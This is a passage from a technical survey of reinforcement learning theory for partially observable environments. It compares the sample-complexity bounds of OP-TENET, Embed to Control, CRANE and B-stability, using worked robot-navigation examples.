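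The floor example has 12 state distributions, 1,728 triple distributions, four moves and 20 steps. With γ = 1.25, α = 1 and a shortfall of 1 out of 20, the theorem requires about 3.5 × 10²² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The smaller power of d_o reduces this to about 1.2 × 10¹⁶. Both numbers are far beyond any experiment, but they stay the same if the floor has a million cells and the scanner has a billion possible readings.

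Later analyses of other algorithms lowered the exponents further. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (2022) gives a bound for linear POMDPs that is linear in the dimension of the emission features and quadratic in a stability constant that replaces γ. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2022) state in *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* that their algorithm also covers the model of Cai and colleagues.

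### How far the bound is independent of S and O

Any finite POMDP fits the assumptions on states and triples if each ψᵢ puts all its weight on one state and each φⱼ on one triple of observations. Then d_s = S and d_o = O³, and the theorem requires a number of episodes proportional to S²O⁹. With 1,000 possible observations, O⁹ is 10²⁷. The smaller power of d_o derived above gives S²O³, while the best tabular bounds grow as S²O. The theorem's bound is therefore worse than the tabular ones when the features contain no information, as LSVI-UCB's is for fully observed problems. S and O drop out of the bound only if a small number of known distributions describes everything that can happen.

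Knowing the distributions matters as much as having few of them. In the die test behind the tabular lower bound of order √O, the tester does not know which faces are heavier. A tester who knew which half of the faces might be heavier could count how often that half comes up, which takes about 1/σ² throws to detect a bias of σ, however many faces there are. OP-TENET's learner likewise knows the φⱼ in advance. If it had to learn them from data, the number of samples it needs could again depend on O. A follow-up, *Embed to Control Partially Observed Systems* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2022), names known features as the main limitation it sets out to remove.

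The bound can also depend on O through the constant α. Suppose that each of the scanner's patterns spreads its probability evenly over N readings, that no two patterns overlap, and that the kernel is 1 for identical triples and 0 otherwise. Two triples from the same product of patterns then coincide with probability 1/N³, so α = 1/N³ and the factor 1/α² in the theorem is N⁶. A kernel that is 1 whenever two triples come from the same three patterns gives α = 1. The learner can choose this kernel before collecting any data, since G depends only on the φⱼ and the kernel. But patterns that do not overlap are the easy case, because the robot could replace each reading with the number of its pattern. When patterns overlap, the distributions can be nearly identical, and no kernel makes such distributions easy to separate.

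The most restrictive assumption concerns the state given the next observation. Suppose the robot knows where the three lifts let it out, but not which cells lead to which lift. The next state is still a mixture of three known distributions. But in one candidate model, cell 57 is the only cell that leads to the first lift. If some reading occurs only after a ride in that lift, then given this reading, the robot must have been in cell 57. The ψᵢ therefore have to include a distribution concentrated on cell 57 and, by the same argument with other candidates, one for each of the 100 cells. So d_s = 100, and the bound again depends on the number of states S. In the linear kernel POMDP, the known features v(s) rule out such candidates.

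The proof needs this assumption because the learner sees oₕ₋₁ but not sₕ₋₁. The data therefore bound a model's error as a function of the observation, while the argument about new policies requires a bound on the error as a function of the state. The left inverse converts the first bound into the second, but only if the error is a linear combination of the ψᵢ. As a function of sₕ₋₁, the error is a weighted sum of distributions of sₕ₋₁ given the next observation oₕ, and the assumption ensures that these distributions are mixtures of the ψᵢ.

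A linear kernel POMDP requires known features on both sides of the transition, leaving only a finite matrix to learn for each action and step, whereas μ can be completely unknown in a linear MDP. The unknown emission functions gₕ are less restricted and can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, as long as every candidate model has a left inverse with norm at most γ.

### The planning oracle

Like the tabular guarantees, the theorem bounds the number of episodes and assumes a planning oracle. Cai and colleagues describe how a practical implementation might use the oracle to search for the most favourable model. They turn the limit on the discrepancy into a penalty that has one adjustable weight for each step and pair of actions, and they represent the test functions by a neural network. Stochastic gradient steps update the model, the penalty weights and the network in turn.

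Small batches of data and episodes simulated in the candidate model are enough to estimate the gradients, so this search uses no additional real episodes. Because every change to the model requires a new call to the oracle, Cai and colleagues recommend updating the network many times for each update of the model. They show that the gradient estimates are correct on average, but do not prove that the procedure finds the optimum the theorem assumes.

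As an example of such an oracle they cite Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, whose algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for a known model with finitely many states and observations. In the notation of OP-TENET, its running time is

H(OA)^(Cγ⁴ log(SH/ε))

for some constant C. Both S and O are back, and O is in the base of a large power. With 100 cells, four moves, 20 steps, a scanner with 8¹⁰ outputs, γ = 1.25 and ε = 0.05, the base is about 4.3 billion and the exponent is about 26C. The two-room sensor's move from an error of 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the exponent by 256. Golowich and colleagues add that oracles that choose the model and the policy together, as OP-TENET's optimistic step requires, seem even harder to implement than ordinary planning.

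## Hidden low-rank transitions with learned features: the Embed to Control algorithm

OP-TENET works only if the learner knows in advance which distributions the states and observations are mixtures of. In *Embed to Control Partially Observed Systems*, Wang and colleagues removed this requirement. Their algorithm, Embed to Control (ETC), learns the features of the hidden transitions while it explores, and its bound on the number of episodes contains neither S nor O. In exchange, both later and earlier observations must carry enough information about the hidden state. (In the published version, *Represent to Control Partially Observed Systems* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023), the algorithm has the name Represent to Control.)

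### A hidden state that reduces to d numbers

The hidden transition kernel has the form

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) ψ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) ψ_d(s′),

where the φ_q(s, a) are d probabilities that sum to 1 and each ψ_q is a distribution over states. As on the floor with three lifts, a transition first draws a factor q and then draws the next state from ψ_q. Wang and colleagues call q the bottleneck factor. The learner knows neither φ nor ψ. It has a set Θ of candidate models, one of which is the true one, and each candidate specifies φ, ψ and an emission kernel for every step. The emission kernels need no linear structure, and the states and observations may be continuous. Because the features are probabilities, d counts hidden factors, and for some kernels this number is exponentially larger than the rank.

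Suppose the agent has just acted and has not yet seen the next observation. Whatever its history, the hidden state then has the distribution Σ b_q ψ_q, where b_q is the probability, given the history, that the last factor was q. The next observation o shifts probability between the states within each ψ_q, so the belief is usually no longer a mixture of the ψ_q. The next transition turns it back into one. If the agent takes action a, the new weights are

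b′ⱼ ∝ Σᵢ bᵢ Kᵢⱼ(o, a),  where Kᵢⱼ(o, a) = Σₛ ψᵢ(s) 𝕆(o | s) φⱼ(s, a).

An agent with these d × d tables can track the d weights without considering individual states. The system behaves like a POMDP with d hidden states, except that each observation also carries information about the next factor.

On the floor with three lifts, d is 3 whether the floor has 100 cells or a million. When the robot did not know which cells lead to which lift, OP-TENET needed 100 state distributions for the 100-cell floor because of its condition on the state given the next observation. ETC drops that condition. But there is one table K for each observation, and there may be infinitely many observations, so the learner cannot estimate the tables one by one. It has to rely on the candidate emission kernels to connect them.

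### What later observations must reveal

A small d is not enough for efficient learning. The combination lock has two hidden states, so d is at most 2, yet learning it takes A^Ω(H) episodes, as Liu and colleagues recall. The agent's observations must therefore also carry information about the factor.

Let g_q be the distribution of the next k + 1 observations, listed for every sequence of k actions, when the current state comes from ψ_q. Future sufficiency requires g₁, …, g_d to be linearly independent, at every step and in every candidate model. Equivalently, the d × d matrix G with entries Gᵢⱼ = ∫ gᵢgⱼ must have an inverse. If f is the distribution of the next k + 1 observations, the weights of the factors are then

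b = G⁻¹ ∫ g f,

and mixing the ψ_q with these weights gives the distribution of the state. A second assumption limits how much this inversion can magnify errors. The total absolute error in the state distribution is at most ν times the total absolute error in f.

In a small example, two lifts have exits in separate parts of the floor. A sensor reads "door" with probability 0.8 after a ride in lift 1 and 0.3 after a ride in lift 2, and "wall" otherwise. The window is a single observation, so k = 0. The inverse gives "door" the weights 1.4 for lift 1 and −0.4 for lift 2, and gives "wall" the weights −0.6 and 1.6. The absolute values sum to 1.8 for "door" and 2.2 for "wall", and ν is the larger sum, 2.2.

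This condition is weaker than the tabular revealing condition because the observations only have to separate d mixtures, not all S states. A longer window helps as it does in an m-step revealing POMDP, with m = k + 1.

The constant ν refers to the inverse built from G, and it can be larger than the problem requires. Suppose the two lifts never produce the same reading. After lift 1, one reading has probability 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 is spread over a billion others. The formula gives the reading with probability 0.1 a weight of about 0.1/0.1² = 10, but a weight of 1 on every reading of lift 1 would identify the lift without magnifying any error. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* uses the smallest norm among all valid inverses, which is 1 here.

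### The algorithm

ETC represents each candidate model by operators like the observable operators of the tabular theory, but with the (k + 1)-observation window in place of a single observation. The operator 𝔹ₕ(a, o) takes the distribution of the window that starts at step h and returns the joint probability of seeing o and then each possible window from step h + 1 if the agent takes action a. As in the tabular theory, products of these operators give trajectory probabilities, which are enough to compute the value of every policy. Wang and colleagues call these probabilities the embedding of the history.

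Let w be the last ℓ observations and actions before step h. Let X(w) be the joint probability of w and each possible window from step h, and let Y(w, a, o) be the joint probability of w, then o and a, and each possible window from step h + 1. The true operators satisfy

𝔹ₕ(a, o) X(w) = Y(w, a, o)

for every w. Since X and Y contain only observations and actions, the learner can estimate both and test each candidate model against them. In iteration t it does the following:

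1. For every step h and every sequence of k + ℓ + 1 actions, the agent plays one episode. It follows the latest policy until step h − ℓ, then takes the actions in the sequence whatever it observes, and records the k + ℓ + 2 observations from step h − ℓ onward.
2. For every step and every sequence, the learner estimates the joint distribution of these observations from all episodes so far, and reads off estimates of X and Y.
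3. It keeps every candidate model whose operators satisfy the identity up to a total absolute error of β/√t, and whose first window has nearly the estimated distribution.
4. Among these models, it finds the model and policy with the highest expected reward. The policy may depend on the whole history, and the agent uses it in the next iteration.

The final output is a policy drawn at random from those found in step 4.

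The second operation uses an estimation subroutine. The theorem assumes that after n samples, the total absolute error of the subroutine's estimate is at most about √(w_E/n), up to logarithmic factors, where w_E is a constant that measures how hard the distributions are to estimate. Maximum likelihood and adversarially trained estimators both satisfy this assumption.

One iteration of Embed to Control takes H·A^(k+ℓ+1) episodes. With A = 4 moves, H = 20 steps and k = ℓ = 1, that is 1,280 episodes, compared with 304 for OP-TENET.

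### What earlier observations must reveal

We can test an operator only on the distributions X(w) that occur in the data, and each is a mixture of the factors. A new policy may mix the factors differently, so the proof must bound the operator's error on each factor separately.

Suppose that before a certain move the robot reads "door" and "wall" equally often. The move leads into lift 1 with probability 0.6 after "door" and 0.4 after "wall". With the sensor from the earlier example, the next reading is then "door" with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The robot never observes a ride that it knows was in lift 1. But combining these two reading probabilities gives the probability of reading "door" in each lift, which is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8 for lift 1 and −2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.3 for lift 2. Since operators are linear, the same combinations apply to errors, so an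 error of e on each mixture becomes an error of at most (3 + 2)e for a single lift.

Past sufficiency generalizes this step. It requires the d distributions of the last ℓ observations, one for each value of the factor, to be linearly independent. The inverse that recovers the factor from them must have norm at most γ, which is 5 in the example. The condition must hold at every step, for every candidate model and under every policy.

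The last requirement is severe. If a policy keeps the robot near doors, so that it reads "door" 95% of the time, the relation between reading and lift is unchanged, but the robot seldom sees what follows "wall", and the norm of the inverse rises from 5 to about 48. As the share of "wall" readings goes to zero, γ grows without limit. If some factor never occurs under a policy, the condition fails because the distribution of past observations given that factor is undefined. In their tabular version of the theorem, Wang and colleagues divide by the probability of each state, so every policy must have a positive probability of visiting every state at every step. A policy that keeps the robot waiting in the first cell of a corridor violates this requirement.

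Easy problems can also violate the condition. Suppose every move sends the robot into one of the lifts with fixed probabilities that do not depend on its cell. The past then gives no information about the factor, so all d distributions of past observations are the same and no inverse exists. Learning is still easy, because the agent can treat each step as a separate bandit problem.

The proof uses past sufficiency only for the true model and the mixtures of policies that the agent has played, which is less than the assumption demands, but the algorithm does not ensure that these mixtures are well conditioned. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* later proved a guarantee for low-rank POMDPs from future sufficiency alone, so the problem itself does not require past sufficiency.

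### The theorem and the price of longer windows

Theorem 5.3 of Wang and colleagues states that, with high probability, ETC returns an ε-optimal policy after

γ² ν⁴ d² w_E² H² A^(2(2k+ℓ)) (k + ℓ) / ε²

iterations, up to constants and logarithms. Multiplying by the episodes per iteration gives a total of order

γ² ν⁴ d² w_E² H³ A^(5k+3ℓ+1) (k + ℓ) / ε²

episodes.

A policy's shortfall is at most H, the largest possible reward, times the error in the trajectory probabilities. An error in one operator passes through all later operators, which together enlarge it by at most ν, for the same reason as in OP-TENET. A second ν comes from applying a candidate's operators to estimated distributions instead of true ones. Together these give ν², which becomes ν⁴ when squared. Inverting the past contributes γ, and transferring errors from old policies to a new one contributes d, the number of factors.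 OP-TENET uses the same transfer argument for its d_s state distributions.

The exponents in the theorem do not quite match the proof. The estimation error is proportional to √w_E, so the number of iterations should grow with w_E, not w_E². The proof also sums errors over all H steps and A^(ℓ+1) action sequences, but the final formula for the shortfall omits one factor of H and one of A, which makes the theorem's dependence on H and A too weak. With both corrections, the number of iterations is of order γ²ν⁴d²w_E H⁴A^(2(2k+ℓ+1))(k + ℓ)/ε².

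The example of the floor with three lifts uses four moves, 20 steps, ε = 1 out of 20, k = ℓ = 1, γ = ν = 2 and w_E = 14. The theorem as stated gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ episodes, and the corrected exponents give about 2.2 × 10¹⁷. Both counts stay the same on a floor with a million cells.

The next table shows how the stated bound depends on the window lengths for A = 4 and H = 20.

| k | ℓ | Episodes per iteration | Factor A^(2(2k+ℓ)) in the iterations | Combined factor A^(5k+3ℓ+1) |
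|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,280 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| 1 | 2 | 5,120 | 65,536 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 2 | 1 | 5,120 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 2 | 20,480 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |

One more step of future multiplies the bound by 4⁵ = 1,024, and one more step of past multiplies it by 4³ = 64. A longer window can still reduce the bound if it lowers ν or γ enough. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 leaves the bound unchanged when ν falls by a factor of about 5.7.

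These bounds are for the worst case, in which only one sequence of k actions reveals the factor. If all A^k sequences reveal it equally well, the learner can average over them, which makes ν smaller by a factor of A^k, so the product ν⁴A^(4k) does not grow with k. To benefit fully, the learner has to set the tolerance β in proportion to A^k + νA^(2k), as the proof allows, instead of the (ν + 1)A^(2k) in the theorem. The number of episodes per iteration still grows by a factor of A with each added step.

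### Where the number of observations has gone

The factor w_E now contains the dependence on the observations. For maximum likelihood over a finite class of distributions, Wang and colleagues give w_E as the logarithm of the size of the class. This class has to contain the distribution of the recorded observations under every mixture of policies the agent might have played. The bottleneck factor limits the size of the class because, once the forced actions begin, earlier behaviour affects the recorded observations only through the d weights of the factor just before them. Each candidate model therefore needs only d adjustable weights per step, and w_E is roughly d plus the logarithm of the number of candidate models, up to logarithmic factors.

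w_E is small if the emission kernels come from a small class, however many readings the sensor has, but large if each reading can be a little more or less likely independently of the others. In the die test behind the tabular lower bound, nearly 2^O sets of faces could be the heavier half, so the logarithm of that number is about 0.7·O. For the scanner with 8¹⁰ outputs, w_E is then about 7 × 10⁸. Some dependence on O is unavoidable here, because the lower bound grows with √O.

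Wang and colleagues also give w_E as a polynomial in d for the kernel-based estimator that OP-TENET uses. That estimator smooths the data with distributions the learner knows in advance, so this value does not apply when the learner has to find its features.

Their tabular analysis replaces the subroutine with counting, so the bound depends explicitly on O. The number of iterations is of order S²A^(10k+2ℓ)O^(2k+2ℓ)H²γ²ν⁴(k + ℓ)²/ε². For k = ℓ = 1 and 1,000 possible observations, the factor O⁴ is 10¹², while the best tabular bounds grow only linearly with O.

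### Competing with short-memory policies

Uehara and colleagues independently gave a guarantee for hidden low-rank transitions with unknown features in the 2022 work that introduced value link functions. Their features may be negative, so d is the rank, not the number of hidden factors. Their guarantee does not require past sufficiency, but it does require every candidate model to meet the tabular one-step revealing condition, with σ in place of α, whereas ETC requires only that the d factors be distinguishable.

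Their learner competes with the best policy that looks back at most M steps. For each candidate model it computes the best such policy, along with value link functions. It then searches for the most optimistic pair of policy and link function whose Bellman errors on past data are small. To collect these data, the agent follows an earlier policy until M steps before the step under test and then acts at random. The error is linear in d features of what happened before this random stretch, so d does not grow with M. The random actions bring in a factor exponential in M, as they do for m-step revealing POMDPs. The bound is

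d² H⁶ A^(M+2) L / (σ²ε²)

samples, up to logarithms, where L is again the logarithm of the number of candidate models. Neither S nor O appears, and as in ETC, the richness of the emission class enters through this logarithm.

The bound is moderate for short memories. With M = 2 and A = 4, the factor A^(M+2) is 256. Comparison with the best policy of any kind requires a longer memory. Uehara and colleagues prove that M = C σ⁻⁴ log(dH/ε) is enough, for some constant C, because errors in the belief fade as new observations arrive. This length depends on the rank d but not on S. For the two-room sensor that is wrong with probability 0.1, σ is 0.8. With d = 3, H = 20, ε = 1 and C = 1, the memory is then 10 steps, and A^(M+2) is 1.7 × 10⁷. If the sensor is wrong with probability 0.4, σ is 0.2 and the formula gives a memory of more than 2,500 steps, which is far longer than the episode, so the bound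 is exponential in H.

ETC competes with policies that use the whole history, and its windows k and ℓ need not grow as ε shrinks. Its advantage therefore depends on past sufficiency and is largest when the sensor is noisy but the last few observations still predict the next factor well under every policy.

Neither OP-TENET nor ETC has a computationally efficient algorithm, because both have to search jointly over models and policies. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning with Tractable Planning* (2023) reduces the computation to supervised learning subroutines by combining maximum likelihood with optimism. It does this first for low-rank POMDPs in which recent observations determine the hidden state, and then for those in which observations only have to distinguish beliefs by a fixed margin.

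## Predictive state rank: one bound for many linear POMDPs

OP-TENET and ETC handle two kinds of structured POMDP, and each needs its own conditions. Zhan and colleagues gave a single analysis that covers tabular, low-rank and linear POMDPs. It centers on the rank of a matrix of probabilities that the agent could in principle measure. The matrix comes from predictive state representations (PSRs), which Littman and Sutton introduced in 2001. A PSR describes the present by the probabilities of future observations instead of a distribution over hidden states.

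### Tests and the rank of their probabilities

A test is a sequence of future observations together with the actions between them. Its probability after a history is the probability that the agent sees those observations if it takes those actions whatever happens. For each step h, let Dₕ be the matrix of these probabilities, with one row for each test and one column for each history of h steps. The PSR rank, d_PSR, is the largest rank of any Dₕ.

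Take the robot in one of two rooms, with a sensor that is wrong with probability 0.1, and suppose the robot stays where it is. After two readings, part of the matrix looks like this:

| Test | After "left, left" | After one reading of each kind | After "right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.890 | 0.500 | 0.110 |
| right | 0.110 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| left, left | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.020 |
| left, right | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
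| left, left, left | 0.720 | 0.365 | 0.010 |

The third row is 0.91 times the first minus 0.09 times the second, in every column. The fourth is 0.09 times the sum of the first two, and the fifth is 0.82 times the first minus 0.09 times the second. The row for every longer test is also a fixed linear combination of the "left" and "right" rows, so the rank is 2.

A set of tests whose rows generate all the others is a core test set, and the vector of their probabilities is the predictive state. After each new reading, the agent can update this vector by multiplying it by that reading's observable operator from the tabular theory and dividing by the reading's probability. The vector is (0.5, 0.5) at the start of an episode, and the reading "left" changes it to (0.41, 0.09)/0.5 = (0.82, 0.18). A second "left" changes it to (0.89, 0.11).

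A core test set may contain many more than d_PSR tests. The O single observations form a core test set in a one-step revealing POMDP, as do all windows of m observations and m − 1 actions in an m-step revealing POMDP. Zhan and colleagues assume that the learner knows a core test set, but not the smallest one.

### Why the rank can be far below the number of hidden states

In a POMDP, the probability of a test t after a history τ is

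P(t | τ) = Σₛ P(t | s) P(s | τ).

So Dₕ is the product of a matrix with S columns and a matrix with S rows, both containing only probabilities, and its rank is at most S. The rank can be smaller than S because rank also allows combinations with negative weights, such as the −0.09 above.

The ring of four cells from the discussion of low-rank MDPs gives a small example. Suppose the last observation of an episode has four possible values, and each of four histories gives it a distribution equal to a different row of the ring's kernel. The rank is 3, but a POMDP needs four hidden states at that step.

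Zhan and colleagues enlarge this gap with a construction that Agarwal and colleagues had used for low-rank kernels. Let n be an even number of people. Each possible last observation is a way of dividing them into pairs, and most histories correspond to a group with an odd number of members. An odd group cannot pair up internally, so at least one member has a partner outside it. The probability of a pairing is proportional to one less than the number of pairs that have one member in the group and one outside. That number of pairs is a sum over the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the rank is at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1, or 191 for 20 people. A theorem about pairings implies that a POMDP for the same process needs at least 2^(cn) hidden states, for a constant c > 0.

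### Linear POMDPs and their rank

Zhan and colleagues call a POMDP linear if the learner knows feature maps u, v, q, w and z such that

Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = u(s′)ᵀ Mₕ v(s, a),  𝕆ₕ(o | s) = q(o)ᵀ Nₕ w(s),  μ₁(s) = θᵀ z(s).

The learner does not know the matrices Mₕ and Nₕ or the vector θ, which determines the distribution μ₁ of the first state. *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* uses a slightly more general definition, in which the emission probability is ⟨nₕ, φ(o, s)⟩ for a known feature vector φ(o, s) of length d_o and an unknown vector nₕ. The earlier form is the special case in which φ(o, s) lists all products of an entry of q(o) and an entry of w(s). Below, d_s1 and d_s2 are the lengths of u and v.

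These definitions drop OP-TENET's condition on the state given the next observation, and they allow negative features. But the learner must also know the features of the state in the emission kernel. In the linear kernel POMDPs that Cai and colleagues studied, the learner did not need to know anything about how emissions depended on the state.

The rank follows from inserting the transition formula into the probability of a test. Let a be the last action of the history τ, and let P(s | τ) be the probability, given τ, that the agent was in state s when it took that action. Then

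P(t | τ) = [Σₛ′ P(t | s′) u(s′)]ᵀ Mₕ [Σₛ v(s, a) P(s | τ)].

The first bracket has d_s1 entries and depends only on the test, while the second has d_s2 entries and depends only on the history. Therefore d_PSR is at most min{d_s1, d_s2}, regardless of the number of states and observations. The bound does not depend on the emission features either. By the same calculation, a low-rank POMDP with d unknown features has PSR rank at most d.

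A small rank limits how many essentially different situations the agent has to explore, but not the number of unknowns. With 1,000 single observations as core tests, each observable operator is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and four actions give 4,000 operators per step. A learner that fits them directly has four billion unknowns per step, even if the rank is 3. In a linear POMDP, the emission features help reduce this to about d_s1·d_s2 + d_o unknowns per step.

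### CRANE

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, CRANE, extends optimistic maximum likelihood (OMLE) from the tabular setting to any class of PSRs. As in OMLE, the learner keeps the models whose log-likelihood on all recorded episodes is within β of the highest. In iteration k, it picks the model and policy πₖ that give the highest value among the models it kept.

Data collection is different. Let U_A be the set of action sequences that occur in the core tests, and |U_A| its size. For every step h and every action sequence in U_A, the agent plays one episode. It follows πₖ up to step h − 1, takes a uniformly random action, plays the sequence regardless of what it observes, and then acts at random until the episode ends.

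Each iteration takes up to H|U_A| episodes. The likelihood of an episode is a product of observable operators, so a candidate model can consist of these operators and need not contain hidden states. If the learner knows that the environment is a linear POMDP, its candidates can be the matrices Mₕ and Nₕ instead.

The guarantee also requires the PSR and every candidate model to be α-regular. Let Kₕ be a matrix whose columns are the predictive states of d_PSR histories, chosen so that they span all other predictive states at step h. A PSR is α-regular if, at every step, some choice of Kₕ has a pseudo-inverse with 1-norm at most 1/α. For the two rooms after one reading, the matrix is [0.82, 0.18; 0.18, 0.82], and 1/α is about 1.56.

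With probability at least 1 − δ, the total shortfall after K iterations is then at most of order

d_PSR² H^(7/2) |U_A|⁴ A² √K / α³,

times a logarithm of the size of the model class, O, A, H, K and 1/δ. For an average shortfall of ε this takes about d_PSR⁴H⁷|U_A|⁸A⁴/(α⁶ε²) iterations, and H|U_A| times as many episodes.

The bound depends on the core tests only through their action sequences. For one action sequence, the probabilities of the possible observation sequences sum to at most 1, so the entries of a predictive state sum to at most |U_A|, even if there are billions of tests. Regularity keeps errors from growing exponentially along the episode. The proof expresses an error in the predictive state as a combination of the columns of Kₕ, which introduces a factor of 1/α. Each column corresponds to a real history, and the probabilities of what follows it cannot grow.

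The exponents in the theorem are larger than the proof requires. At each step h, the last part of the proof bounds the operator errors by a sum of two terms. The first is proportional to d_PSR·A²|U_A|^(3/2)/α and grows with √K. The second is proportional to d_PSR²·A|U_A|³/α² and does not grow with K. Zhan and colleagues bound this sum by a single product. If we keep the terms separate and multiply by the outer factor |U_A|/α, the part of the total shortfall that grows with √K is proportional to d_PSR·A²|U_A|^(5/2)/α². For small ε, the number of iterations then grows with d_PSR²/α⁴ instead of d_PSR⁴/α⁶.

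Some dependence on α is unavoidable. Zhan and colleagues prove that for every α below about 0.35 there is an α-regular PSR, with a constant number of hidden states and observations, for which any learner needs on the order of min{1/(αH), A^(H−1)} samples to find a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability at least 1/6. This shows that the upper bound must contain 1/α, but little more. For H = 20 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is only about 50 samples.

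### What regularity asks of the past

The matrix Kₕ reflects both how well observations distinguish the hidden states and how well past histories do. In the two-room example, Kₕ is the emission matrix times the matrix of beliefs after each reading. Both factors have an inverse of norm 1.25, so the inverse of Kₕ has norm 1.25² ≈ 1.56.

Now suppose the robot changes rooms with probability 0.499 at every step. One step after the reading "left", the robot is in the left room with probability 0.5008, so the next reading is "left" with probability 0.50064. After the reading "right", the next reading is "left" with probability 0.49936. The two columns of the matrix are almost equal, and 1/α is 781. The factor 1/α⁶ in CRANE's bound is then about 2 × 10¹⁷. But the sensor is as accurate as before, and the problem is easier because past readings hardly matter for choosing an action.

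If the probability were exactly 0.5, the rank would drop to 1 and the difficulty would vanish. So the constant in the regularity condition, like the one in ETC's past sufficiency, can be enormous even for an easy problem. Regularity does avoid the bottleneck factors that ETC needs, and Zhan and colleagues present it as possibly milder than the conditions of Cai and Wang and their colleagues.

### B-stability

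*Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* removes the demand on the past by bounding the growth of errors directly. Let q be any vector with one entry per core test at step h, such as the difference between two predictive states. Multiplying q by the operators for a sequence of future actions and observations gives a number for each complete future. Write 𝓑ₕq for the list of these numbers. A PSR is Λ-stable if, for some choice of its operators and for every q and h,

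max_π Σ π(future) |(𝓑ₕq)(future)| ≤ Λ‖q‖⋆,

where π(future) is the probability that policy π chooses the actions in that future. If the core tests are single observations, ‖q‖⋆ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In general it lies between that sum and the sum divided by √|U_A|.

In the two-room example, suppose the learner overestimates the probability of "left" by 0.01 and underestimates that of "right" by the same amount, for a total error of 0.02. Inverting the emission matrix turns this into an error of at most 0.025 in the belief. Given the room, the probabilities of all futures under any policy sum to 1, so the total error over futures is also at most 0.025. Hence Λ is at most 0.025/0.02 = 1.25, even when the robot changes rooms with probability 0.499.

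The algorithm is again optimistic maximum likelihood, with one change in how the agent collects data. At each step h it plays a single episode and draws the action sequence at random from U_A, instead of playing one episode for each sequence. An iteration therefore takes H episodes. If total reward is at most 1, the number of episodes needed is of order

d_PSR · A |U_A| H² Λ² L / ε²,

up to logarithms, where L is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class.

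Part of the improvement over CRANE comes from working with squared errors. Maximum likelihood bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is the sum of (√p − √p′)² over all outcomes. Summed over past policies, these distances stay below about 2β, where β is of order L. Stability and the random actions then bound the sum of squared operator errors by a quantity of order Λ²A|U_A|β. An argument like the elliptical potential uses this to bound the errors under a new policy, which adds one factor of d_PSR to the number of episodes. Zhan and colleagues convert to sums of absolute errors before this last step, which adds a second factor of d_PSR.

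The dependence on the stability constant improves for a different reason. Zhan and colleagues bound an error and the effect of all later operators on it separately, and each bound contributes a factor of 1/α. The B-stability proof bounds each error together with the later operators that act on it, so the shortfall contains only one factor of Λ.

The same theorem covers several classes at once. (In the table, a POMDP is m-step decodable if the last m observations and the actions between them determine the hidden state.)

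| Class | Rank at most | Stability constant Λ | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-step revealing, smallest singular value α | S | √S/α | S²A^m H²L/(α²ε²) |
| Hidden rank d, future-sufficient with constant ν | d | √(A^(m−1)) ν | dA^(2m−1) H²ν²L/ε² |
| Hidden rank d, m-step decodable | d | 1 | dA^m H²L/ε² |
| α-regular PSR | d_PSR | √\|U_A\|/α | d_PSR A\|U_A\|² H²L/(α²ε²) |

The second row applies to the problems ETC solves, but doesn't need ETC's condition on the past. For the earlier example with three lifts, windows of two observations, ν = 2 and a model class with L = 14, the bound is about 1.7 × 10⁹ episodes, compared with 4.7 × 10¹⁴ for ETC's theorem. The bound in the first row can still depend implicitly on the number of observations, because the smallest singular value is tiny for a perfect sensor with many readings per state. The constant ν avoids this dependence.

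Two other algorithms have nearly the same bound on the number of episodes. Explorative E2D keeps a probability distribution over models and chooses policies that balance expected loss against information gained. MOPS samples models from a distribution that favours those with high values. The paper leaves open how much computing time all three algorithms need.

### The bound for linear POMDPs

For a linear POMDP, the rank is at most min{d_s1, d_s2} and L is about (d_s1·d_s2 + d_o)H. The number of episodes is therefore of order

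min{d_s1, d_s2} · (d_s1·d_s2 + d_o) · A |U_A| H³ Λ² / ε².

The emission features increase only the number of unknowns, so d_o enters the formula linearly and does not multiply d_s1·d_s2. The formula does not depend on S or O, provided that Λ does not.

Take the floor from the OP-TENET example, with three lifts whose exits the robot knows, four zones, four moves and 20 steps. Then d_s1 = 3 and d_s2 = 16, one entry for each pair of zone and move. Each scanner reading comes from one of 12 known patterns, with probabilities that depend on which of four known kinds of surroundings the cell has, so d_o = 48. One reading is enough to separate the three exit distributions, with Λ = 1.25. For a shortfall of 0.05 out of a total reward of 1, the bound is

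3 × (48 + 48) × 4 × 1 × 8,000 × 1.5625 × 400 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁹ episodes,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Twelve more patterns would double d_o and raise the bound by half.

With the same 96 unknowns per step and a regularity constant of 1/α = 1.25, CRANE's bound is about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ episodes. OP-TENET's theorem required 3.5 × 10²² episodes for a similar floor, although its learner had less information about the sensor. The best tabular bound, for 100 cells and 8¹⁰ readings, is above 10²⁰.

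The features may also contain no information. A tabular POMDP is a linear POMDP with d_s1 = S, d_s2 = SA and d_o = SO. With a one-step revealing sensor, so that |U_A| = 1 and Λ = 1/α in the 1-norm, the formula gives

S(S²A + SO) · A H³/(α²ε²) = S²O(1 + SA/O) · A H³/(α²ε²).

This bound equals the best tabular bound given earlier for revealing POMDPs, but the LSVI-UCB and OP-TENET bounds become much worse than the tabular ones when the features provide no compression.

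### Where log O comes from, and how it disappears

CRANE's theorem contains the logarithm of the number of observations, even for linear POMDPs. Most of this dependence comes from the covering number of the model class, which is the size of the smallest finite list that has a close representative for every model. The proof needs such a list for the same reason that the LSVI-UCB proof does.

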